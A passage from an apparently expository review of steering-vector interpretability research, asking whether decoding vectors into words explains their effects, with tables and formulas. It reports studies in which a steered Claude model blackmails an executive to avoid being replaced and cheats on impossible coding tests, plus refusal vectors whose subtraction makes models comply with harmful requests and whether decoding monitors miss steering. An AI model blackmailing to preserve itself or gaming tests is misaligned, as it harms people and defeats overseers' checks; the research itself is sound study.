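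Nadaf cites two further differences between the families, but neither separates Mistral from the other two. The first is in activation patching, where Nadaf copied hidden states between runs steered with vectors from different templates and measured how often the correct answer returned. In the first version of the paper, the average was 0.28 to 0.30 for the Llama models, 0.18 to 0.22 for Mistral and 0.10 to 0.21 for Gemma, which puts Mistral in the middle. The second is in vector length. Gemma's vectors average about 280 in length, compared with 16 to 21 for Llama and 10 to 13 for Mistral, so Llama is much closer to Mistral than to Gemma.

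The sample is also small for a claim about model families, since the six models are three pairs of closely related ones.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that safety monitors based on decoding into words are "blind" to this kind of steering in widely used models. A monitor that reads only middle layers might miss it, but the evidence doesn't show that a monitor would miss it if it also read the last layer at each token the model writes.

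### Why did Billa find that reading predicts steering?

Billa found that steering works where the lens can read the answer, while Nadaf found that it can work where the lens can't. These findings seem to contradict each other, especially since both studies include the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and both subtract one average hidden state from another. But the two studies take those averages over different kinds of prompt.

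| | Billa | Nadaf | Todd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Prompts with one answer minus prompts with other answers | Correct examples minus incorrect examples | Sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads |
| Effect | Same answer for every query | Answer depends on the query | Answer depends on the query |
| Layers where it works best | Late | Mostly early | Early and middle |
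| Measure of success | Rise in the probability of the target as the next token | Answer appears in the next few tokens | First token of the answer ranks first |
| Decoded tokens | Often the target answer | Mostly fragments | Often possible answers |

Billa's vectors are answer directions. Before the model has worked out the answer, the average hidden states for "Asia" and "Europe" prompts may hardly differ in ways that matter to the output, so a vector from an early layer may do little to steer the model. In late layers the states do differ in these ways, but by then the lens can also read the answer.

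Nadaf's vectors carry information about the task, and the model works out the answer. So the vectors have to be applied before the layers that look up the capital or form the plural. In Llama, they often worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers were readable with the lens only near the end of the network. Where Nadaf could measure both, the median gap between the best layer for steering and the first layer with a readable answer was 12 layers.

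*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found a similar dependence on depth in vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning. A vector in the last layer mostly raised the probability of opening words such as "To" and "Step". The vector one layer earlier acted through both the feed-forward block and the unembedding, and made words that describe steps in a process more likely.

The choice of prompts made the two 2026 studies appear to disagree more. In Billa's five broader groups of questions, Gemma 2 2B answered 60–78% correctly without steering, so there were correct answers for the lens to decode. Nadaf's disputed cases come mostly from prompts that the model fails. The two studies don't conflict on the 58 combinations where both steering and reading work.

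They do conflict over Billa's practical advice not to expect much from this kind of steering when the peak reading is below 5%. In Nadaf's base Llama model, the readings for colours and categories were below 2.5% even when a match anywhere in the lens's top ten counted, but steering reached 48% and 40%. The advice makes sense for answer directions, but it would lead a researcher to reject task vectors that work.

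### Why did Todd and colleagues' vectors decode to sensible words?

Nadaf also decoded the vectors themselves. In the base Llama model, the past-tense vector has "deo", "aber" and "aday" among its top tokens, and the antonym vector has "nts", "ible" and "ward". Past-tense, plural and Spanish vectors all steered with more than 90% accuracy while decoding to fragments like these. In every model, an average of at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens (fewer than two) matched an answer from the task. Decoding with the restricted tuned lens raised the highest average to only 5.3%.

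That measure is strict because it counts only answers on the task's own list. "Helmets" would count as a miss for the plural vector unless "helmet" was one of the 90 inputs. But even a looser measure would not count "deo" as a past tense. For the same task, the vectors that Todd and colleagues took from GPT-J decoded to words such as "received" and "changed".

The first version of Nadaf's paper describes decoding function vectors as new, although Todd and colleagues had already done it. It also attributes the subtraction method to Todd and colleagues, but their function vectors come from a small set of attention heads. Because the two kinds of vectors are built differently, that could explain much of the difference in the words decoded from them.

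Those heads attend mainly to the example outputs, so their average output on prompts about capitals probably contains something that capitals have in common. Nadaf's subtraction may remove this shared part. If the incorrect examples paired countries with the wrong capitals, both averages would contain it, and subtracting one from the other would largely cancel it out. The remainder would mostly reflect whether the pairs followed a rule. Decoding the two averages separately would show whether this happened.

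Depth probably matters too. Nadaf's best vectors often come from the first quarter of the network, where even ordinary hidden states usually decode to noise. Todd and colleagues' sum includes the output of a head near the end of GPT-J, and outputs that late are closer to the form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Comparing both kinds of vector in the same model and at the same layers would separate the effect of depth from the effect of subtraction.

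The fragments fit Nadaf's view that the vectors are instructions rather than answers, but only weakly support it, since an early-layer vector could also hold words in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. The steering results are better evidence, because a single capitals vector led to the right answer for 88% of countries, and a vector that pushed the same capital every time couldn't do that.

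Selecting heads doesn't guarantee a readable list either, since Todd and colleagues' French vector decoded no better than Nadaf's Spanish ones. The first-letter vectors in Nadaf's base Llama model did give a readable list, with single characters making up about 82% of their top tokens, but that list doesn't show which letter the model will give for a particular word.

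## Do decoded words explain vectors that change a model's behaviour over a whole answer?

A vector that makes a model name a capital only has to change one word. Researchers also use vectors to change how a model solves a maths problem or whether it cheats on a test, and these effects build up over hundreds of tokens. A small boost to one word can then matter a great deal, because the model reads everything it has written so far before it chooses the next token. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

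p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1))

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when its answer begins with "To" and 20% when it begins with anything else. If it begins with "To" 10% of the time, it solves 24% of problems overall. A vector that made it begin with "To" 90% of the time, and did nothing else, would raise the total to 56%. The vector would decode to "To", and that word would fully account for the improvement, although nobody could guess from the word alone that the vector helps with maths.

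A vector might strengthen a concept, such as desperation, and decode to words for that concept. It might instead change how later layers process the text in a way that no word in the vocabulary describes.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to add the vector after the last layer, at every token the model writes. There it can only change the scores that direct decoding shows. Lippl and colleagues did this for six behaviours in Phi-4, and in every case the effect was smaller than when they added the vector in an earlier layer. Researchers can also leave the vector at its usual layer and remove the part that decodes to the relevant words, as Wu and colleagues did with tool names. Or they can add the whole vector and block the model from writing those words. These are the results one would expect:

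| How the vector works | Added only after the last layer | Added without the part that decodes to the words | Added with the words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosts the words it decodes to | most of the effect remains | effect mostly disappears | effect mostly disappears |
| Strengthens a concept through the part that decodes to its name | little effect | effect shrinks | effect mostly remains |
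| Changes processing with no matching word | little effect | effect remains | effect remains |

### Can one opening word improve a model's maths?

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* comes closest to testing a pure word boost on a long task. The researchers added a vector to one layer's output at every token and trained only that vector, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and "greedy" means it always picked the most likely one.

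| Model | No vector | Last layer | Next-to-last layer | Best single layer | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sampled | 14.3 | 29.4 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen, greedy | 24.8 | 38.7 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama, sampled | 11.7 | 14.7 | 20.1 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Llama, greedy | 21.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 26.6 | 28.4 |

The top decoded token for Qwen's last-layer vector is "To", and the vector's cosine similarity with that token's row of the unembedding matrix is 0.37. When the researchers appended "To" to each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. That is about three quarters of the vector's gain and, with sampling, more than a third of the gain from training the whole model. The decoded word explains most of this vector's effect, and it works much as in the invented example.

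Llama's last-layer vector is less closely aligned with any one token. Its top tokens, variants of "Step" and "final", have a cosine similarity with it of at most 0.12. Appending "Step" to the prompt also helped, and with greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. The researchers suggest the vector helped less because it also affects every later token, where making the same words more likely may do harm.

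Training a vector at the last layer is in one way a stricter test than moving an existing vector to the end of the network, because training searches for the fixed boost that helps most. With sampling, this boost achieved 51% of the gain from full training in Qwen and 20% in Llama. The best vectors from earlier layers achieved 87% and 88%, so they probably do something that a fixed boost can't. The comparison isn't conclusive, because training may have missed a better last-layer vector, and the result with "Step" suggests that a boost limited to the first token could do more.

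The researchers also ran the output-only control on the next-to-last vector. When they added this vector after the final layer instead of before, accuracy dropped to about the level reached with the last-layer vector in both models. Its additional improvement over the last-layer vector therefore depended on how the final layer processed it.

In Qwen, that processing let the vector make different words more likely in different places. It raised the probability of "To" at the start of an answer, replaced "solution" with "calculations" mid-sentence, and elsewhere made a line break or Python's comment symbol more likely. A single decoded list couldn't show where each of these changes would happen. The researchers didn't report the same control for vectors from the middle layers, whose effects they found harder to trace.

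### A backtracking vector that doesn't decode to "wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" partway through a problem and then try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that causes backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B.

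Ward and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in 300 of the model's reasoning texts. The vector is the average hidden state shortly before these sentences minus the average over all the texts. The best position was about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They also ran the original Llama model on the same texts and extracted a second vector in the same way. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

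Adding either vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Neither vector made the original Llama model backtrack.

To check whether the vectors simply boost such words, the researchers computed a decoded score:

s(v) = average of (W_U · v) over all tokens containing "wait" or "but"

The layer-10 vector from the original model had no significant positive score, yet it worked about as well as the one from the reasoning model. Vectors from later layers scored highly but were less effective. A researcher who chose the vector with the most suitable decoded words would have chosen a worse one.

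The score is imprecise because it counts any token that contains "but", which would include "button", "attribute" and "distribution". A vector could therefore strongly raise "Wait" and still have a low average. The score still picked out the later-layer vectors, so the difference between layers is informative. But a ranked list of the layer-10 vector's tokens would be better evidence that the vector doesn't decode to "Wait".

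Even if the vector doesn't directly boost "Wait", it may still work through that word. Later layers could turn the vector into a boost for "Wait", and writing "Wait" could then lead the model to change its approach. Ward and colleagues argue only against a direct boost. Their main measure counts how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm", so it can't separate the word from the behaviour. When they checked by hand, about 83% of the sentences picked out by these keywords were real backtracking. By GPT-4o's labels, the figure was 63% without steering and 48% at the two highest steering strengths, although GPT-4o mislabelled some genuine cases. Steering may therefore add some "waits" that don't lead to a new approach.

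A useful test, like the one with "To", would be to insert "Wait" into unsteered answers at the points where the steered model writes it, and compare how often the model then changes its approach. Ward and colleagues didn't report such a test.

The original model doesn't respond to the vector, which suggests that the vector relies on processing that fine-tuning added, because a direct boost to "Wait" would reach the output in both models. But the original model may give "Wait" such a low probability that even a large boost wouldn't show.

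The reasoning model also seems easy to push into backtracking. Adding random noise to its hidden states made it write "Wait" noticeably more often, though not as often as adding the vector did. The vector's direction is also present in much of the model's ordinary text, whether or not the model is about to backtrack. Ward and colleagues, who tested only one reasoning model, conclude that this direction is probably one of several signals that trigger backtracking.

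### Emotion vectors that decode to their own names

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the best candidates for concepts that decode to their own names. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) told the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which hidden states varied most in emotionally neutral text.

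The resulting vectors usually decode to words for the emotion, although the stories were supposed to avoid those words. Adding an emotion vector also reliably made the matching emotion word more likely as the next word after "He feels".

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect longer behaviour in a scenario where the model works as an email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

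| Vector | Top decoded tokens | Blackmail when the vector is added |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | rises to 72% |
| Calm | leis, relax, thought, enjoyed, amusing | falls to 0% |
| Angry | anger, angry, rage, fury and a swear word | peaks at low strength, then declines |
| Happy | excited, excitement, exciting, happ, celeb | falls |
| Sad | mour, grief, tears, lonely, crying | falls |

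The figures for "desperate" and "calm" are for vectors 5% as long as an average hidden state. Subtracting the "desperate" vector at the same strength reduced the blackmail rate to 0%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%.

Someone who saw only the decoded words might have predicted the results for "desperate" and "calm", but would also have needed to know how desperate and calm people tend to behave. The other results are harder to predict. The happiness and sadness vectors have opposite word lists, yet both reduced blackmail. Strong steering with the anger vector reduced it because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so had no secret left to threaten to reveal. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, apparently by removing the model's moral doubts.

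Boosting certain words could explain some of this. With the "desperate" vector added, the model's written reasoning became frantic, so the model may have written urgent words first and then acted on them. But the vector was a tenth as strong as in the "He feels" test, so its direct boost to "desperate" would have been roughly a tenth as large.

The coding test is harder to explain as a boost to particular words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The steered model detected that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and used a shortcut that fails on other lists. The published transcript shows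 no sign of desperation, so emotional words can't have redirected the text in that run.

But that is a single transcript, and subtracting "calm" did leave visible traces, such as outbursts in capital letters. Counting the decoded words in all the steered transcripts would show how typical that transcript is. For either test, the researchers don't report adding the vectors only after the last layer or blocking the decoded words.

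### Steering words that the model only reads

The design of another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues rules out a direct word boost. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science to helping with fraud, and asked the model to choose between two at a time, labelled A and B. They added an emotion vector only at the tokens that described an activity in the question. A vector added at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, so it can influence the choice between A and B only through attention.

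The researchers summarised the choices as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise would mean that an activity previously chosen half the time was chosen 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how closely the emotion tracked the model's preferences without steering.

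This is good evidence that the vectors do more than promote words, but the vectors may have changed the activity's meaning as well as its appeal. The experiment used vectors half as long as an average hidden state. At that strength, the model sometimes got an activity wrong when asked to describe it. With the "blissful" vector, it described defrauding elderly people as making someone's day brighter, a misreading that would naturally lead it to prefer the activity.

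The vectors tracked the model's preferences about equally well at every layer, but adding them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. So an emotion can be read from a layer where adding its vector has little effect.

None of these tests shows whether the part of a vector that decodes to the emotion's name is the part that changes behaviour. Removing that part, restoring the vector's length and repeating the blackmail test would test this. The effect may also depend on particular neurons and attention heads, since *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) reports that adjusting a selected set of them made a model express a chosen emotion more reliably than steering did.

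### Vectors that decode to an emotion and make a speaker deny it

Sofroniew and colleagues also found vectors with similar decoded words but a very different effect. They generated conversations in which one speaker hides an emotion, such as an employee who desperately needed a promotion but calmly praises the colleague who got it. For each hidden emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that speaker's lines to get a vector. The vectors for negative emotions decode to words for those emotions.

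When the researchers added these vectors, the speaker usually denied the emotion. In one prompt, David is desperate because his marriage is falling apart. Without steering, he admits he is confused and doesn't know what to do. With the vector added, he replies, "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." With the fear vector, a man whose life is in danger says he isn't afraid of anything.

In these two replies, the decoded word appears, but with "not" in front of it. A researcher who only counted how often the model wrote "desperate" or "afraid" would conclude that decoding had worked. In the printed example for sadness, David says he is fine and doesn't use the word "sad".

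Researchers call these emotion deflection vectors, and they have little in common with the ordinary emotion vectors. When Sofroniew and colleagues removed nearly everything the two sets shared, the deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length and still decoded to the hidden emotion. So at least two directions can decode to the same emotion, one for expressing it and one for holding it back. The deflection vectors had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail, whereas the ordinary "desperate" vector more than tripled it.

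These conversations are selected examples, and the deflection vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a short word list can reveal a vector's topic without revealing what the vector will make the model write about it.

### Hundreds of vectors with one effect

Conversely, very different vectors can cause the same behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* cites an experiment that found more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code. The experimenters started with a vector that made a small Qwen chat model answer ordinary requests with Python code when added at layer 8. They then used an optimiser to find new vectors that were at right angles to all the previous ones but led to similar hidden states at layer 16.

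Geometry limits how much these vectors can have in common. If v₁, …, v_N are all at right angles and u is the unembedding row for one token, then

cos²(v₁, u) + … + cos²(v_N, u) ≤ 1

No single word can be a prominent part of most of the 800 vectors, because their squared cosines with any one token can add up to at most 1. At most seven such vectors could be as closely aligned with one token as Qwen's last-layer vector is with "To", where the cosine is 0.37 and its square is about 0.137. Across all 800, the average squared cosine can't exceed 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A random vector in this model's 2,048-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of 0.022 with the same token.

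The vectors could still change the model's behaviour through words if they decode to different coding words, such as "class", "def" and "import", since each would lead the model to continue with code. They could also share a weak component that affects the output because the vectors are long. The new vectors were much longer than the first, and when the experimenters shortened some of them to the first vector's length, the model stopped writing code. Decoding all 800 would show whether they decode to many coding words or mostly to nonsense.

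Researchers can't always find a vector at right angles to the original that works as well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained replacements at right angles to the reasoning vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, and neither worked as well as the vector it replaced.

The experiment with code suggests decoding the change in the hidden state at layer 16 rather than the vectors themselves. The optimiser made the vectors' effects similar at that layer, so the resulting lists of words should be more similar too. The reasoning vectors in Qwen followed a related pattern, although the researchers trained each one separately. By layer 20, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the vector trained at layer 20. But after the last layer, the average changes caused by vectors from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another.

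Decoding that final change would show which words a vector promotes on average after the later layers have processed it, but would miss much of the change at individual tokens. For the layer-14 vector, the change at a single token had a cosine similarity of 0.71, on average, with the overall mean change, so a fixed list of words would capture only about half of the change, measured by squared length.

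## What carries the rest of the effect, and can it be put into words?

A vector raises the scores of its own decoded tokens, and any other effect it has comes from changing what later layers add to the residual stream. For small vectors, calculus gives a compact formula for this change, and the formula shows which part of the vector's effect direct decoding leaves out.

### The first-order formula

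Suppose that two layers remain after the point where a researcher adds v to the hidden state h. The first layer adds f₁(h), and the second adds an output computed from everything before it:

final state = h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

Let F₁ and F₂ be the two layers' Jacobians, or tables of derivatives. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole computation is

J = (I + F₂)(I + F₁) = I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁

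Leaving normalisation aside, a small v therefore changes the logits by about

W_U J v = W_U v + W_U F₁v + W_U F₂v + W_U F₂F₁v

The first term is the direct effect. The other three are the effects that pass through the first layer alone, the second layer alone, and both in turn. Each additional layer doubles the number of terms, so 18 remaining layers give 262,144. Direct decoding keeps only the direct effect, which may still be the largest term, since many of the others could be tiny or cancel out.

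The toy model shows how the formula can fail. Its later neuron favours "Rome" only when the third coordinate of the hidden state exceeds 1. The table gives the change in the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", in that order. The averaged Jacobian is the mean of the Jacobians at (0, 0, 0), where the neuron is off, and (0, 0, 2), where it is on.

| Hidden state | Added vector | Direct decoding | Jacobian at that state | Averaged Jacobian | Actual change |
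|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) | 2, 0 | 2, 12 | 2, 6 | 2, 12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 6 | 2, 8 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (⅓, 0, 1) | 0.67, 0 | 0.67, 0 | 0.67, 2 | 0.67, 0 |

In the second row, the neuron is off at the hidden state, but the vector is large enough to switch it on. The Jacobian at the hidden state therefore doesn't predict the rise for "Rome", while the averaged Jacobian predicts the right word. In the third row, the shorter vector doesn't take the neuron past its threshold, so the rise for "Rome" that the averaged Jacobian predicts doesn't happen.

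Real models have smoother thresholds, but many more of them, and attention and normalisation are also nonlinear. A quick check is to halve the vector. If the changes in the logits don't roughly halve too, the formula is unreliable at that strength.

### How a later layer can respond

In a feed-forward block, an added vector raises the activation of some neurons and lowers that of others, which changes how much of each neuron's value vector the block writes. An attention head can respond in two ways. If α_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j, adding v at position j adds this to the head's output at position i:

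α_ij · v W_VO

Apart from the attention weight, this contribution is the same on every prompt, so it can hardly account for the part of a function vector's effect that depends on the query. The vector can produce that part only by changing where heads attend or by combining with the query in a feed-forward block.

Changing where a head attends works differently. *DISCO* (2025) derives what happens when a researcher adds a vector q to a head's queries. Leaving out a scaling factor, the ratio of attention on any two tokens j and m changes by

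exp( q · (key_j − key_m) )

The head shifts its attention towards tokens whose keys have a larger inner product with q. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't shift attention, because it changes all the attention scores for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering a model's queries redirects attention, and that stronger steering redirects it more. Forcing attention to stay roughly unchanged removed most of the steering effect. So attention patterns can carry an intervention's effect, at least when the intervention acts on the queries.

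### Blocking one route at a time

Steering vectors added to the residual stream don't always use that route. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this with vectors that control whether a chat model refuses a request. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector at every token makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

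The researchers then blocked one route at a time. To block changes in attention, for example, before each new token they ran the model without steering, saved all its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with when the researchers subtracted the vector. The last column also includes tests in which they added the vector to produce refusals.

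| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 85 | 83 | – |
| Changes in where heads attend | 74 | 70 | 70 | 9 |
| All changes in the values that heads copy | 6 | 25 | 33 | 64 |
| The vector's own contribution to those values | 20 | 47 | 37 | 47 |
| The vector's own input to feed-forward blocks | 57 | 9 | 50 | 45 |

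Attention patterns mattered little, and most of the effect depended on what the heads copied. The losses add up to more than 100 points because the routes overlap. For example, when a feed-forward block responds to the vector, its output also changes the values that later heads copy.

The feed-forward blocks matter more in Llama than in Gemma. Blocking the vector's input to them almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Llama but reduced it by only 23 points in Gemma. An explanation based only on attention heads would therefore miss much of the vector's effect in Llama.

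The experiment's design may partly explain why attention played a small role. Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token, which shifted all the keys in a similar way. Such shifts largely cancel out, though normalisation and the encoding of positions make the cancellation inexact. Researchers add function vectors only at the last token. Refusing also doesn't require the model to find a particular item in the prompt, whereas choosing a tool from a list does. Repeating the experiment with function vectors would show whether attention plays a small role there too.

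### Words that appear after one attention head

The part of the vector v that goes through a head's values is easy to decode because it is v multiplied by a fixed matrix. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each refusal vector by the final gains of the head's input normalisation and by W_VO, then decoded the result.

One of their Gemma vectors, trained rather than computed from averages, decodes to scraps of web pages such as "httphttps" and "disambiguazione". After passing through a head in layer 16, it decodes to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A head in layer 22 gives "integrity", "honesty" and "subversive", and one in layer 23 gives the beginnings of "wouldn't", "don't" and "isn't". A reader could guess from the heads' outputs that the vector has to do with refusing.

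The displayed words need cautious interpretation because the researchers chose them from the top 20 for each head, and chose the heads for their importance to steering. The layer-16 head also gave words for "forbidden" with all three kinds of refusal vector they tried. All three may contain the same signal, but a head that mostly writes such words might produce them from almost any input. Passing random vectors through the same head would distinguish these explanations.

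Better evidence that different refusal vectors share a mechanism comes from the connections they act through. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributes to steering. In each model, about 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the logits. In Gemma and Llama, the set found for one kind of refusal vector also worked for the others, although the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. So two vectors can decode to different words and still act through much the same parts of the model.

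### Can the heads' outputs replace the vector?

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* tried to reproduce a vector's effect from what attention heads do to it. The researchers trained a task vector θ for the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, multiplied it by the W_VO of every later head, and added up the results:

θ_heads = Σ θ W_VO, over all heads in later layers

They rescaled this sum to the length of θ and added it to the model in place of θ. It restored much of θ's improvement in accuracy. The same procedure worked in four other models but failed in three.

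Those failures don't rule out the route through values, because the reconstruction is crude. It gives every head equal weight, regardless of how much the head attends to the prompt. It also inserts the outputs of late heads many layers too early, so the model processes them again. A more robust result is that switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most to the prediction reduced accuracy far more than switching off random heads, in all eight models.

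A similar reconstruction from feed-forward blocks recovered much less, and adding it to the reconstruction from heads didn't help. The researchers conclude that feed-forward blocks contribute little of their own. But they fed θ to each block by itself, and a neuron may respond to θ only in combination with the hidden state, as in the toy model with antonyms. A fairer calculation would subtract the block's normal output from its output with θ added:

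change in block's output = MLP(h + θ) − MLP(h)

In Cheng and colleagues' blocking experiment, which avoids this problem, feed-forward blocks mattered a great deal. The two studies used different kinds of vector, so both results could be right.

### Working backwards from two words

The same researchers also constructed a working vector from words, which is the closest anyone in this literature has come to putting an early vector's effect into words. They used a film-review task in which every answer is "positive" or "negative". They added many noisy copies of a trained vector at one layer, recorded the changes in the final hidden state, and fitted a single matrix M that maps the first to the second. They then made a new vector from the unembedding rows of the two answers:

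v_new = Mᵀ (e_positive + e_negative)

This direction raises the two answers' scores the most if the later layers act like M. After rescaling, it worked about as well as the trained vector at most layers. The trained early vectors decoded to irrelevant tokens, but when the researchers applied the rotation contained in M, the vectors decoded to words related to the task.

So two words can describe the effect of an unreadable vector, once we know how later layers transform it. This task is an easy case, though, because its answers are the same two words on every prompt. The vector can make both more likely and leave the model to choose between them. A vector trained on another true-or-false task also seems to have conveyed which words to choose from. It reached 46% accuracy on a second task with the same two answers, about what guessing between them would give, and close to zero on tasks with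 other answers. The researchers don't report building a vector this way for capitals or antonyms, where each query has its own answer.

### When later layers push back

Later layers can also weaken a vector's direct effect. Evidence for this comes from experiments that remove a middle layer's output, in which later layers make up for much of the loss. McGrath and colleagues traced this to two responses. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less.

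This compensation was very regular in places. At layer 23 of 32, it accounted for 92% of the variance in how much later layers' direct effects changed. If later layers respond to additions in the same way, they would cancel much of a vector's boost to its decoded tokens, and direct decoding would overstate the vector's effect. McGrath and colleagues didn't test additions, but they warn that blocks of this kind make it risky to interpret a layer by unembedding its output.

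Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The researchers found such repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect barely correlated with the effect of removing the head.

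Part of the repair involves no later component except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this part may be as much as 30%. If S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the head's removal, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to an original logit of 15. If removing the head shrinks the final hidden state so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Adding a vector that lengthens the hidden state has the opposite effect.

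Repair that varies from token to token is hard to describe with one list of words. In the feed-forward blocks, a few neurons do most of the cancelling, and which neurons these are varies from prompt to prompt.

### Decoding through an averaged Jacobian

Applied to a vector instead of a hidden state, the Jacobian lens gives each word w the score

score(w) = e_w · Γ J_ℓ v

Here J_ℓ is the average Jacobian of the later layers, and Γ, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes in its version of the formula, represents the learned gains of the final normalisation. Researchers can rank all words by this score. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also approximates the vector as a sum of a few words' directions with positive weights, which avoids filling the list with near-synonyms.

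Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. They write the length of the averaged response as a product:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the model's response to a small push along v. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. The value of ρ_τ is high if the response stays similar from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is high if the response is similar across texts. In four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

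A function vector may have a low ρ_c because it is meant to produce a different answer for each query. Suppose a vector's responses on 100 country prompts all have the same length, but each points towards a different capital and they are all at right angles to one another. Their average is then a tenth as long as each response, so ρ_c is 0.1. The average would keep only what the responses share, perhaps a weak push towards capitals in general.

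The usual Jacobian lens may not reveal even that, because researchers average it over general text, where few passages require naming a country's capital. The lens would suit a function vector better if they averaged over prompts from the task and measured only the effect on the next token. To see why the model answers "Pretoria", a researcher would need the Jacobian for the South Africa prompt itself.

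How well the lens works also depends on the layer. *U-Space* (2026) used the lens to study uncertainty and got its best results in the middle to late layers. A variant designed to read early layers more cleanly did not improve results there.

### How much of a concept vector is in the words?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment separating the part of a vector that the Jacobian lens can express in words from the rest. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, such as a sport, and recorded the hidden state just before its answer. They subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector, then approximated that vector as a sum of the lens's directions for 16 words, with positive weights. This sum typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's squared length.

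Next they asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and they tried to replace its choice with another item. They rescaled every change to the same size and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five answers:

| Directions used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the concept vectors made of 16 words' directions | 59% |
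| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have come from later layers converting the rest into directions the lens can read. When the researchers held the two words' readings at their normal values throughout the network, the effect fell to zero.

A small, readable part of the vector produces nearly all of the effect on which concept the model names. The rescaling matters, though, because the researchers made this part roughly four times stronger than it is in the original vector, where it has 6–7% of the squared length and so about a quarter of the length. The test also favours the lens, because it measures which word the model says, and the lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words.

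Gurnee and colleagues also found computations that bypass the readable part. For example, when the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it can use the length of a line without that length appearing in the lens. A vector that makes a model translate could work through the readable part or bypass it, and no one has reported splitting a function vector into readable and unreadable parts.

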